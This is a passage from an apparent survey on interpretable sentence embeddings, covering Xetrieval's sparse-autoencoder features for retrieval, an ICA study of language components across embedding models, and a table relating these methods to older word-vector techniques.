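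For the Marx passage, this gave "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". Only the first was active in the document's original vector. The predictions can't contain information that the original vector lacks, since that vector is the networks' only input, but they can strengthen a weak part of it enough to activate a feature.

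Xetrieval's labels also scored higher than those of the standard autoencoder and an untrained one when the language model that wrote the labels used them to predict which texts activate a feature. Many earlier studies did not include an untrained autoencoder as a control.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the shared features affect the score by editing the document's original vector. On all seven datasets, erasing the shared features' directions lowered the document's similarity to the query, and keeping only those directions raised it. The effects were reversed for features active in the document but not the query.

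Much of this follows from geometry. Suppose the query is (1, 0), the document is (0.6, 0.8) and a shared feature points along (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Erasing the feature from the document leaves (0, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0 with the query. Keeping only the feature leaves (0.6, 0), which has a cosine of 1. The same happens with any direction the two vectors share, whatever its label.

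The more informative comparison is with the standard autoencoder, whose features had smaller effects. Cai and colleagues used equal numbers of features from both, but this meant using all of the standard autoencoder's shared features, while they could choose the strongest of Xetrieval's. That gives Xetrieval an advantage unrelated to how good its dictionary is.

A separate experiment used 30% of the queries to find features that tend to be active in both a query and its relevant documents, then weakened or strengthened those features for the remaining queries. Weakening them made the search results worse on most datasets, and strengthening them usually kept or improved the results, except on a collection of tweets. So the features as a group carry information that matters for search, although the experiment didn't test any single label.

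Each vector in Xetrieval has up to 256 active features, about as many as in the sparse word codes of Faruqui and colleagues. The dictionary also depends on its training text. Several of the standard autoencoder's labels describe step-by-step guides and technical explanations, which are common on Stack Exchange. Cai and colleagues warn that the dictionary may need retraining for a new language or a specialised field.

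### What ICA finds

ICA has had a narrower use with sentence embeddings. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) applied ICA to 25 current embedding models, using pairs of texts that differ in a known way, such as an English sentence and its French translation. They reduced each model's vectors to 32 components, subtracted one text's components from the other's, and averaged the sizes of the differences over all pairs.

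If one component stood for language and the others for content, an English sentence might have the embedding (1, 0.8, 0.1) and its French translation (−1, 0.8, 0.1). The difference, (2, 0, 0), is entirely in the first component. Differences between English and French were concentrated in this way in the model multilingual-e5-large-instruct, but not in Google's EmbeddingGemma. The words most closely tied to the components with the largest differences also fitted the task, so these components can be named.

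Models with a sharper peak were better at finding translations. For ten languages paired with English, the rank correlation between the sharpness of the peak and the benchmark score was 0.80 to 0.95. This is not very surprising, because a sharp peak means that a sentence and its translation agree on all but a few components, and a model that gives translations nearly the same vector can match them easily. When Myntti and colleagues shuffled the English and Greek sentences so that the pairs no longer matched, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.22, which fits this explanation.

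The method works less well for other differences. For questions and their answers in 13 languages, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.76, so the step from a question to its answer often does not lie along a few directions. With many more components, either no peak appeared or the program failed to converge, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to their small and uniform datasets. So far, the evidence supports a few readable components, such as language, but not a readable set of axes for the whole space.

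### Word-level ancestors

Most of these methods closely resemble an older one for words, and the same difficulties tend to come back:

| Sentence method | What gets a name | Word-level ancestor | Difficulty in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb | Every dimension, in advance | Osgood's rating scales | Someone has to choose the scales and collect the answers |
| CQG-MBQA and the hierarchy | Every dimension, in advance | Densifier's axes, learned from labelled words | An axis can pick up whatever goes along with its labels |
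| S3BERT | Blocks of dimensions, in advance | GloVe trained with thesaurus groups | Only the chosen aspects get a place |
| iBERT | Senses, after training | Word vectors as weighted sums of senses | The senses come without names |
| Xetrieval | Features, after training | NNSE and later sparse word codes | The features depend on the training data |
| ICA | Components, after the analysis | ICA on word vectors | There are never more axes than dimensions |
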